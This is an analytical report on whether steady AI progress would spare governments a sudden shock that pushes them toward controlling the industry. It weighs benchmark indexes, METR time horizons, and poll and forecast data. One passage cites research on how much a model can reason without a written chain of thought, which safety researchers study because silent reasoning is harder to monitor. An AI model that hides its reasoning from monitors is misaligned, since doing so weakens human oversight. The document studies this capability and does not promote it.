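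The reply is that AI has choke points that electricity lacked. Any country with coal or a river could generate power, and the principles were in textbooks. To train a frontier model, a company needs very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few firms in the world can make, in data centers that are hard to hide. The finished model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. Chips are comparable to uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons, since both are difficult steps that a government can watch and try to deny to others. Methods that make training cheaper are also worth protecting, and researchers carry some of them in their heads, which is a reason for Aschenbrenner's secure site. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it already treats chips as a security matter.

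A Hindustan Times column makes a different objection to the analogy. Electricity users had to wait for power lines and the invention of electric motors, whereas AI users need only the computers already on their desks. Raw AI is therefore much closer to a finished product than electricity was, and the government cannot count on controlling the last few steps. The columnist expects the state to regulate or even monopolize the most capable systems while cheaper ones transform ordinary business.

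The choke points may not hold. A company cannot take back model weights once it has published them, and several Chinese companies publish theirs. The Cipher Brief says that export controls are becoming less effective, which would fit the shrinking Chinese lag it reports. If the choke points are weak, a government has less to gain from taking over the industry, although it may still want to guard whatever lead remains.

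One of Martin and Halina's five differences was that, when they wrote, no AI program came near the spending of the Manhattan Project. By 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, frontier AI companies were deploying more capital as a share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Although spending on this scale resembles a crash program, it supports premise 5 because the money is private. A government that sees companies already spending at this rate has less reason to commit 0.4 percent of GDP of its own, and it may want control over what they are building far more than it wants to pay for it.

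### Control without a shock

The skeptic's argument assumes that a shock is what makes governments act. Some writers on AI policy argue instead that slow, visible progress makes government control more likely. Governments exist in large part to protect national security, and their security officials look for technologies that could change the balance of power. If AI improves steadily in public, these officials have years to notice, whereas a sudden leap inside one laboratory might give them weeks.

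Governments could also start small. An official might first ask a company to keep his agency informed, without a legal order. Later the government could require background checks for staff, set security rules for model weights, screen foreign customers, or limit access to computing power, and in the end it might buy shares. Each measure makes the next a smaller step. Some call this "soft nationalization". People who predict it, though they do not necessarily want it, think it is far more likely than an outright takeover, because the companies that own the leading laboratories are among the largest in the world and a seizure would meet enormous legal and political resistance.

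Washington moved some way in this direction in 2026, though it did not buy or seize anything. DW reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the Department of Commerce lifted the controls about three weeks later. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a libertarian critique, objects that the executive can impose such controls without a specific statute, a published reason or any right of appeal. It also cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, as saying that the government would probably impose them again on a company that did not "cooperate".

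These measures are an ambiguous example of control without a shock, because officials may well have been reacting to models capable of advanced cyberattacks, which the same critique notes had appeared that year. An earlier case is less ambiguous. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the administration, recalls that a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in late 2024, before DeepSeek's January 2025 release. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a federal AI program, and compared the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

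A comparison in an executive order doesn't commit the government to anything, though, and export controls are regulation rather than mobilization. Calls for state control are even weaker evidence. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central management or public ownership. He opposes such demands, but his observation doesn't depend on that. If they come with every new technology, they don't show that AI is about to receive exceptional treatment.

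Gradual progress could also make AI harder for governments to control. The first event that alarms a government might come only after chips, methods and capable models are already widespread. Officials would have had years to notice the progress, but nothing would have forced them to decide by a particular time. How long governments have to respond depends heavily on the order in which abilities arrive. If AI systems can do many ordinary jobs long before they can do AI research, disruption of the job market gives governments a warning and some time to act on it. If both abilities arrive together, that warning comes just as AI progress accelerates.

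### Which premises need evidence

Some of the skeptic's case is logically sound. An observer who follows AI continuously and expects the right rate of progress will not be surprised when progress stays on trend, except by threshold effects. If AGI has no agreed definition, people cannot all recognize its arrival on the day it happens. The electricity analogy shows that a technology can be vital to the military without the state owning it. That undermines a confident forecast of a Manhattan Project for AI but does not rule one out.

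Companies and governments hold models back, so it is not generally true that public sale leaves nothing to reveal. The open questions are how far these models are ahead of the public ones and how fast they are improving. Daily life would look calm whether people were used to AI or merely ignoring it, so telling the two apart requires surveys and experiments.

Whether small steps prevent a shock depends on three quantities: how fast capability is growing, how fast people think it is growing, and how long ago they last looked. The last two matter most for members of Congress, senior officials and the journalists they read, because surprise among these groups moved policy in 1957. Investors are a useful comparison because they lose money when they underestimate the pace. If even they regularly underestimate it, a busy senator probably isn't keeping up.

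## Capability measurements: how gradual AI progress has been

The skeptic's first premise, that AI improves in small steps, is the easiest of the five to check, because researchers score almost every important model. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A single benchmark can show progress only over a limited range, because every model scores near zero when the problems are too hard and near 100 percent when they are too easy. The best models now go from the bottom of that range to the top in a year or so.

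Researchers can track progress for longer by linking many benchmarks or by replacing the percentage of correct answers with a measure that isn't capped at 100%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, combined nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the one testing companies use to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. A statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores under the rule

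expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because models of neighboring generations share benchmarks, GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can be compared on the same scale even if hardly any test suits both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and these two values fix the rest of the scale.

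| Released | Model | ECI | Epoch's trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 165.3 |

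The frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4. GPT-4 led the index for longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points. Progress then sped up. In one analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. In another, it separates out reasoning models, a type OpenAI introduced in September 2024 that writes out long working before answering. Record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, and record-setting models of the older type by 6.

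Since then, record scores have stayed close to a straight line. Thirteen reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks, and none was more than 2.2 points from the line, or about two months of progress. Astra is a better test than those thirteen because Epoch fitted the line before Astra was released. Extended to the day OpenAI began rolling out Astra, the line reached 165.3. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166. Epoch recalculates old scores when new results come in, so a difference of one point means little.

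The closest thing to a jump came when reasoning models arrived. The best model scored 130 in June 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 that December. At 6 points a year, a gain that large would have taken about two years instead of six months. GPT-4 may have been a comparable step, since Epoch scores versions of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, between 113 and 118. But Epoch warns that its pre-2023 estimates are very uncertain, so it is unclear how fast the best models were improving when GPT-4 came out.

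Some of the steadiness comes from averaging. Lee splits Astra's score by field and finds a record 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Because the ECI combines forty benchmarks, a leap in one field changes it only a little. Similarly, an index of Soviet technology that averaged rockets with computers, cars and telephones would hardly have moved when Sputnik launched in October 1957. So although the ECI is good for detecting changes in the general rate of progress, it is a bad way to detect the sudden arrival of one dangerous ability.

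Epoch AI looked for the same 2024 acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch may have found no acceleration there because developers have not trained their models much for such conditions, though it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

### METR's time horizon

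METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that can work through many steps, then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times. A curve fitted to the results gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one-half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI works on them, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

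*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. The doubling times it reports depend heavily on the start date used.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The last row probably slightly overstates the speed-up. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, which lowered its estimates for some older models and raised them for newer ones. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent values by up to 20 percent, only a third of one doubling. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling every 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

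The ECI gives much the same figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The straight line on Epoch's chart and the exponential curve on METR's therefore show the same progress, and whether it looks "linear" or "explosive" depends on the unit.

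METR's measure has now reached the kind of ceiling it was meant to avoid. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but it has few that take a person longer than a working day or two. The estimate then depends on a few results, so one broken task or a different choice of curve can shift it by hours. If a model released after May had a horizon ten times as long as the trend implied, METR could not have detected this with its current tasks.

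The tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people METR times have no more background than a new hire. Naam compared horizons predicted from the ECI with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which would make the predictions too high by factors of 33 and 41. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two that by then led the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

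Agents have still improved quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's chart would lead a reader to overestimate what these agents can do today, though someone who tried one in March and gave up would underestimate it.

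### A possible second speed-up since late 2025

The latest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November after METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that this is roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

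If the whole frontier had sped up like this, progress would no longer be close to its recent trend. But the result depends on which models and methods are used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 once METR included models from all developers. A simple explanation, given by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, is that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was later to adopt the large-scale training behind reasoning models. The two speedups did not double the frontier's pace twice, because OpenAI led the frontier after the first and Anthropic caught up after the second.

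This fits the public index, where Astra arrived on schedule, but the index leaves out models the public can't use. METR counted several that Anthropic had trained between July and October and not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the acceleration is hard to deny once these models are included. He concedes that with public models alone, one can still argue that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For now, progress could be steady among public models and faster inside Anthropic.

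### Two benchmarks that jumped

Progress on individual tests was much less smooth in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best model scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September.

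Those figures are comparable because the foundation ran the models in the same harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. On the day it measured 62.7 percent for Astra, the foundation also measured 99.9 percent using a harness with memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the higher number. Someone who compared that number with the March result would have seen a rise from near zero to nearly 100 percent in six months, but more than a third of that rise came from the change of harness.

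FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems that can take specialists days or longer. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 percent. Between the two scores, Epoch, which runs the test, found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The scores therefore come from different versions of the test, but the errors explain little of the rise. Even if correct answers had been marked wrong on 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems, fixing those problems would have raised a score of 5 percent to only about 9 percent.

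Other models' scores rose too. In OpenAI's comparison, which the software vendor Vellum reproduces, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent on the corrected set and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 percent. Astra solved about four more problems than Fable 5, which was released three months earlier.

The formula behind the ECI shows how a steady rise in the index can produce such a climb in scores. The best models of July 2025 were at about 147.5 on the index, and Astra is at 166. If those values correspond to scores of 5 and 97.6 percent, the steepness s is about 0.36 and the difficulty D is just under 156. On that curve, a model at 150 would score 11 percent, a model at 156 about half, and a model at 162 around 90 percent. With the index rising by 14 points a year, scores would go from 10 to 90 percent in ten and a half months. The curve is only a rough guide. It predicts 92 percent for Fable 5, close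 to its actual score, but 89 percent for Opus 5, which scored considerably lower.

It also changes which gains look large. On ARC-AGI-3, the rises from 0.5 to 30 percent and from 30 to 63 percent are about the same size in points. If the scores follow a curve like this one, the first rise required more than three times as large a gain in capability as the second. A newspaper reader who first notices AI when it passes half the problems would then be seeing only the late part of its growth.

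### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about the same pattern in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of their examples was adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got almost every sum wrong, but the model with 13 billion did much better. This worried people who thought about safety, because they could not have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

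Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. In a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. Under such a rule, a sum is correct only if every digit is right, so the chances of getting each digit right multiply, as they do in a long chain of steps. When the researchers counted the wrong digits instead, the models improved steadily with size. They also found that, with enough test questions, the small models did slightly better than chance.

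Wei replied that people who ask for a sum want the right sum. Both sides had a point, since the best measure depends on the purpose. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting because it gives warning, but judging when a model becomes useful or dangerous requires looking at complete successes.

Later work still finds some sudden jumps in ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task makes the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this lets researchers predict whether an ordinary model trained with up to four times as much computing power will have the ability. At the pace of recent years, a fourfold increase is roughly one year's growth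 in the computing power used for training. Advance warning is therefore possible, but someone has to run the right experiment for the ability in question, and nobody does this for every ability that might alarm a government.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, looked for discontinuities in the history of other technologies and published its main results in 2020. For each trend, such as building height or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, its researchers calculated the earlier rate of progress and how many years of progress at that rate a single advance represented. They counted an advance of ten years or more as a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years as a large discontinuity.

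AI Impacts examined just under 40 trends and found at least one discontinuity, or sudden jump in progress, in about half of them and a large one in about a third. The ten events that produced the clearest large jumps include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per pound, and a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than earlier materials. These shares overstate how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts picked many of the trends after people suggested that they contained one. It found less discontinuity in AI's past, where neither four decades of chess programs nor AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the modern boom in image recognition, produced a jump of ten years' progress.

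The size of a technical jump is a poor guide to how strongly the public reacts. The first intercontinental ballistic missiles are on the list of discontinuities, for the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Sputnik was probably not a discontinuity, but it alarmed Americans far more.

By this standard, general AI progress has been gradual. At the slower, pre-2024 rate, ten years of progress would be 60 ECI points, while GPT-4 and Astra are 40 points apart. The method can't be applied to ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath Tier 4, because neither test existed long enough before its scores rose sharply to establish an earlier rate. New benchmarks often look discontinuous for this reason. Their designers choose problems that current models can't solve, so the recorded scores start near zero.

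### Surprise among people who wrote down a forecast

Benchmarks and indexes measure what AI systems can do. Measuring surprise also requires knowing what people expected, and the best evidence of that is a forecast written down in advance.

Models normally reason in writing, which lets people check how they reached an answer. Safety researchers want to know how much a model can work out silently, because silent reasoning is harder to monitor. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applied METR's idea to 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer at once, without a written chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5.5, from April 2026, could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The researchers' median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the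 decade.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that in September, Astra's time horizon without chain of thought was probably 15 to 40 minutes. At the earlier rate of progress, the gain over GPT-5.5 would have taken two to four years, but it took less than five months. This is the strongest candidate for a discontinuity in recent AI, though Astra solved so much of the test that the researchers would not rule out anything from 8 minutes to an hour. The composite index, meanwhile, was within a point of its trend line.

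Experts have also been wrong about the general rate. Zvi recalls that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Changes in the rate also take a long time to confirm. Epoch's report testing for the 2024 break came out in April 2026, nineteen months after the first reasoning models. Someone who assumed until then that the time horizon was doubling every seven months, when it was actually doubling every four, would have underestimated it by a factor of about four.

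So even people who measure AI professionally are sometimes surprised by it. But their forecasts concern quantities that few outsiders have heard of, such as silent reasoning, and errors in those forecasts don't alarm Congress. Senators' expectations are much vaguer, and testing models cannot show how far those expectations lag behind what the models can do.

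## Surveys and experiments: whether people get used to gradual change

Surveys and experiments come closer than model tests to measuring what people expect, and they can be used to check Altman's claim that people soon adjust to each new ability. Some of the most direct research on gradual change is about the climate, not AI. It can show how people lose track of a slow trend, but not how quickly they would do so with AI.

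### How long unusual weather seems unusual

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to estimate how quickly people stop finding a temperature unusual. They collected 2.18 billion posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the posts about weather in each county and week. Some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, often only in certain seasons, so the researchers could compare places where a given temperature was new with places where it had been common for years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

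People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded when that weather recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the sample, a week 3 °C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew no extra comment once a county had experienced such weeks for more than five years in a row. Hot, humid weeks stopped drawing extra comment even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

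People might have stopped posting about the cold because they had bought better coats and no longer minded it. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Mood was still worse than usual in these weeks after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped talking about the temperature without becoming any happier with it. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. They then applied their estimates to a high-emissions projection for this century. In about a quarter of the projected years, the temperature was below what people had come to expect, even though the country grew much hotter.

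This result depends on how slowly the climate changes. If a town warms by 0.3 °C a decade, someone whose idea of normal is five years out of date is wrong by 0.15 °C, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in temperature. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a five-year-old estimate is wrong by a factor of about 33,000. People may well update their picture of AI faster than that of March weather, but they would have to do so every four months to stay within a factor of two of the truth.

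Moore and colleagues also warn that their findings cover only average temperatures, and that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. A cyberattack that closes a hospital is more like one of these disasters than a change in average temperature, so people may find it harder to get used to as well.

### Lakes that froze and lakes that did not

A slow trend can also look sudden, depending on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told American participants about a fictional town known for skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years. The other half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers paired the graphs so that both showed equally strong trends over time.

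The researchers recruited 799 people and kept the answers of 766. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperature graph. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. People who saw the lake graph even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The pattern held in a repeat with 440 people, and in a version with 301 people in which the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 for the lake graphs and 6.7 for the temperature graphs.

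A further experiment, with 398 people, tested one explanation. The researchers asked participants whether their graph contained a point where the pattern changed markedly. No graph did, because the chance of freezing had fallen at a constant rate. Yet 73 percent of people who saw a lake graph reported such a point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. Participants who thought they saw a sudden change rated climate impact higher, whichever graph they had seen.

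A statistical model that looked for sudden changes and weighed the evidence optimally was prone to the same error. Temperatures vary a good deal from winter to winter, so the model could attribute a small drift to that variation. But a lake either freezes or doesn't, so a run of mostly frozen winters followed by mostly open ones looks like two separate periods. Feelings may also play a part, since people might care more about losing their skating than about a few degrees. When the researchers replaced "froze" with a dull label about temperature, the effect shrank somewhat for weak trends but changed little when the trend was clear.

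News about AI often has the same yes-or-no form, such as whether a model won a match or broke into a network. Success at a task like the 32-step attack can jump, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people may see a sudden break even when the success rate is rising slowly. The yes-or-no format made this mistake more common, but more than half of the participants who saw temperatures also reported a break. Participants saw 80 years of history in about two minutes, whereas people get news about AI one story at a time. The researchers asked how serious the change was, but did not ask what anyone should do about it.

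### Polls before and after four AI events

Four events might have moved public opinion on AI: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, DeepSeek's release of its model in January 2025, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in early April 2026, and the calls to slow AI development in September 2026. To measure the effect of any one event, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after it. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots and that comparable long-run data is rare.

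Three American survey series help show whether people get used to gradual change. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives six readings of whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, from November 2021 to June 2026. YouGov repeated several questions in the months around DeepSeek's release, and MarketingProfs reported one of YouGov's earlier readings. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March 2026 with another from June and July.

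| Event | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37% (November 2021) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023) |
| DeepSeek | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 36% (December 2024) | 37% (March 2025) |
| DeepSeek | AI will have negative effects on society (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024) | 40% (March 2025) |
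| Claude Mythos | Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 78% | 76% |
| Claude Mythos | AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos | Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% | 61% |

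Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Americans were no more concerned than they had been a year earlier. By the following August, concern had risen 14 points, the largest change in the table. In between, millions of people had tried the chatbot, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and many prominent researchers had signed public warnings, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. The change took months, whereas Sputnik made almost everyone aware of satellites within a month.

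Concern then stopped rising. Pew's figure was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 36 points over the same period. The flat average combines opposite trends by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

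Fear that AI would end the human race hardly changed between December 2024 and March 2025, before and after DeepSeek's release. The share of people expecting AI to harm society rose by six points over the same period, barely more than chance could produce between two samples of about 1,100 people. It rose another six points between April and June without a comparable event, so the increase looks more like a steady trend than a response to DeepSeek.

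Concern about extinction from AI has not moved in one direction either. In a very large YouGov poll in the spring of 2023, 46 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 36 percent by the end of 2024, then rose to 43 percent by June 2025. People can apparently get used to the idea of an AI catastrophe and later start worrying about it again.

None of these questions measures the fear that DeepSeek was most likely to raise, that the United States was losing its lead. The Annenberg survey came closest in early 2026, with a question about how AI would affect American competition with China. Forty-three percent of respondents expected a negative impact, 5 percent expected a positive one, and 30 percent were unsure. Annenberg asked this only once, over a year after DeepSeek's release.

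**Claude Mythos.** The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence on any of the four events because 1,241 people answered both. The government's order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models also came between the two surveys, or just before the second. Yet people reported hearing no more about AI than before, and their expectations of it did not get significantly worse. If Mythos frightened people in April, the fear had faded or disappeared by mid-June.

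Opposition to local data centers is the exception. It rose by 12 points, and by about the same amount among people who answered both surveys, far more than chance would explain. A proposed data center is something nearby residents can support or oppose, and it is much easier to picture than a model they are not allowed to use. But the surveys did not ask people why they had changed their minds, and the reasons may have had more to do with electricity bills than with AI.

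Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, with AI harming the political process in third place. The survey ran from 7 to 21 April, just after the Mythos announcement. But according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, this was the first year in which the survey asked specifically about AI, so Americans may have been just as afraid in 2025, and the ranking is not clear evidence of a jump that Annenberg missed.

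On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable AI systems, and several pollsters ran surveys within days. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey from 13 to 15 September in which 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, found that most people wanted AI slowed and very few wanted it stopped, partly because they thought the country had to stay ahead of China. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that by the end of the month, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

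These are large shares, but without an earlier answer to the same question, they don't show that Amodei changed anyone's mind. The only long-term comparison available suggests that the public is becoming more divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found in September that the share of liberals with this worry had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent. Among conservatives, it went from 45 percent to 44 percent over the same three years.

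Fear for jobs has grown more steadily than these other worries. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, before the Mythos announcement. On a similar Pew question about the next 20 years, the share rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Because each series has only about one reading a year, any of these increases could have been sudden, but all three pollsters found increases over different periods.

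### Worried, but about other things first

People who had fully got used to AI would presumably not be this worried about it. But this worry has little effect on what voters want from politicians. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. This is a little like the Twitter result, in which cold weeks still worsened people's mood after they had stopped commenting on them.

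Polls look very different after a sudden shock. According to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern*, 46 percent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By August 2026 the share was under 1 percent. So people get used even to a sudden and terrible event, but only after the government has had time to act on their fear. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security about fourteen months after the attacks.

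Polls are weak evidence of what a government will do. In 1957 the alarm that mattered was in Washington, and many citizens stayed fairly calm. A senator who reads that two-thirds of voters think AI is moving too fast might treat it as a reason to act, or might decide not to because so few of them would vote on the issue. National samples contain too few officials, legislators and editors to show whether those groups are less surprised than everyone else.

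Altman's claim also implies that people should grow calmer as they use AI more, and the people who use it most are less worried. In the Annenberg survey that ended in July, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. In Chapman's survey, 55 percent of people who never use AI feared its effect on politics, compared with 46 percent of weekly users.

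But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so these gaps don't show that using it makes anyone calmer. Young adults are a counterexample. Pew reports that most Americans under 30 use chatbots, yet their concern has risen from 29 to 55 percent since December 2022. Using AI every day may make people less amazed by it while giving them more reasons to dislike it. These polls also measure only concern, so they don't show whether people are less surprised by AI.

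### Specialists who expected too little

Forecasting panels measure surprise more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and experienced forecasters. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model almost met that forecast seven months early, reaching 3.1 hours in May. If this task length kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate estimated by the UK AI Security Institute, it would pass 3.4 hours within about three weeks and reach roughly ten hours by the end of the year, about three times the forecast.

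The experts also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. These are only two quantities, and a panel's median doesn't reflect the members who expected more. But the forecasts for silent reasoning and for Anthropic's speed-up were also too low. The Epoch index stayed close to its trend, so a leap in general ability doesn't explain the miss. If a year of ordinary progress can surprise specialists, it is hard to believe Altman's suggestion that everyone else's expectations keep up.

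The experts' error also makes advance warning a weaker safeguard than it was in 1957, when Eisenhower's analysts had told him to expect a satellite. A president who planned for 2026 using these experts' median forecast would have been about seven months behind by May, with no reason to suspect it.

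## Market evidence: whether AI progress is already priced in

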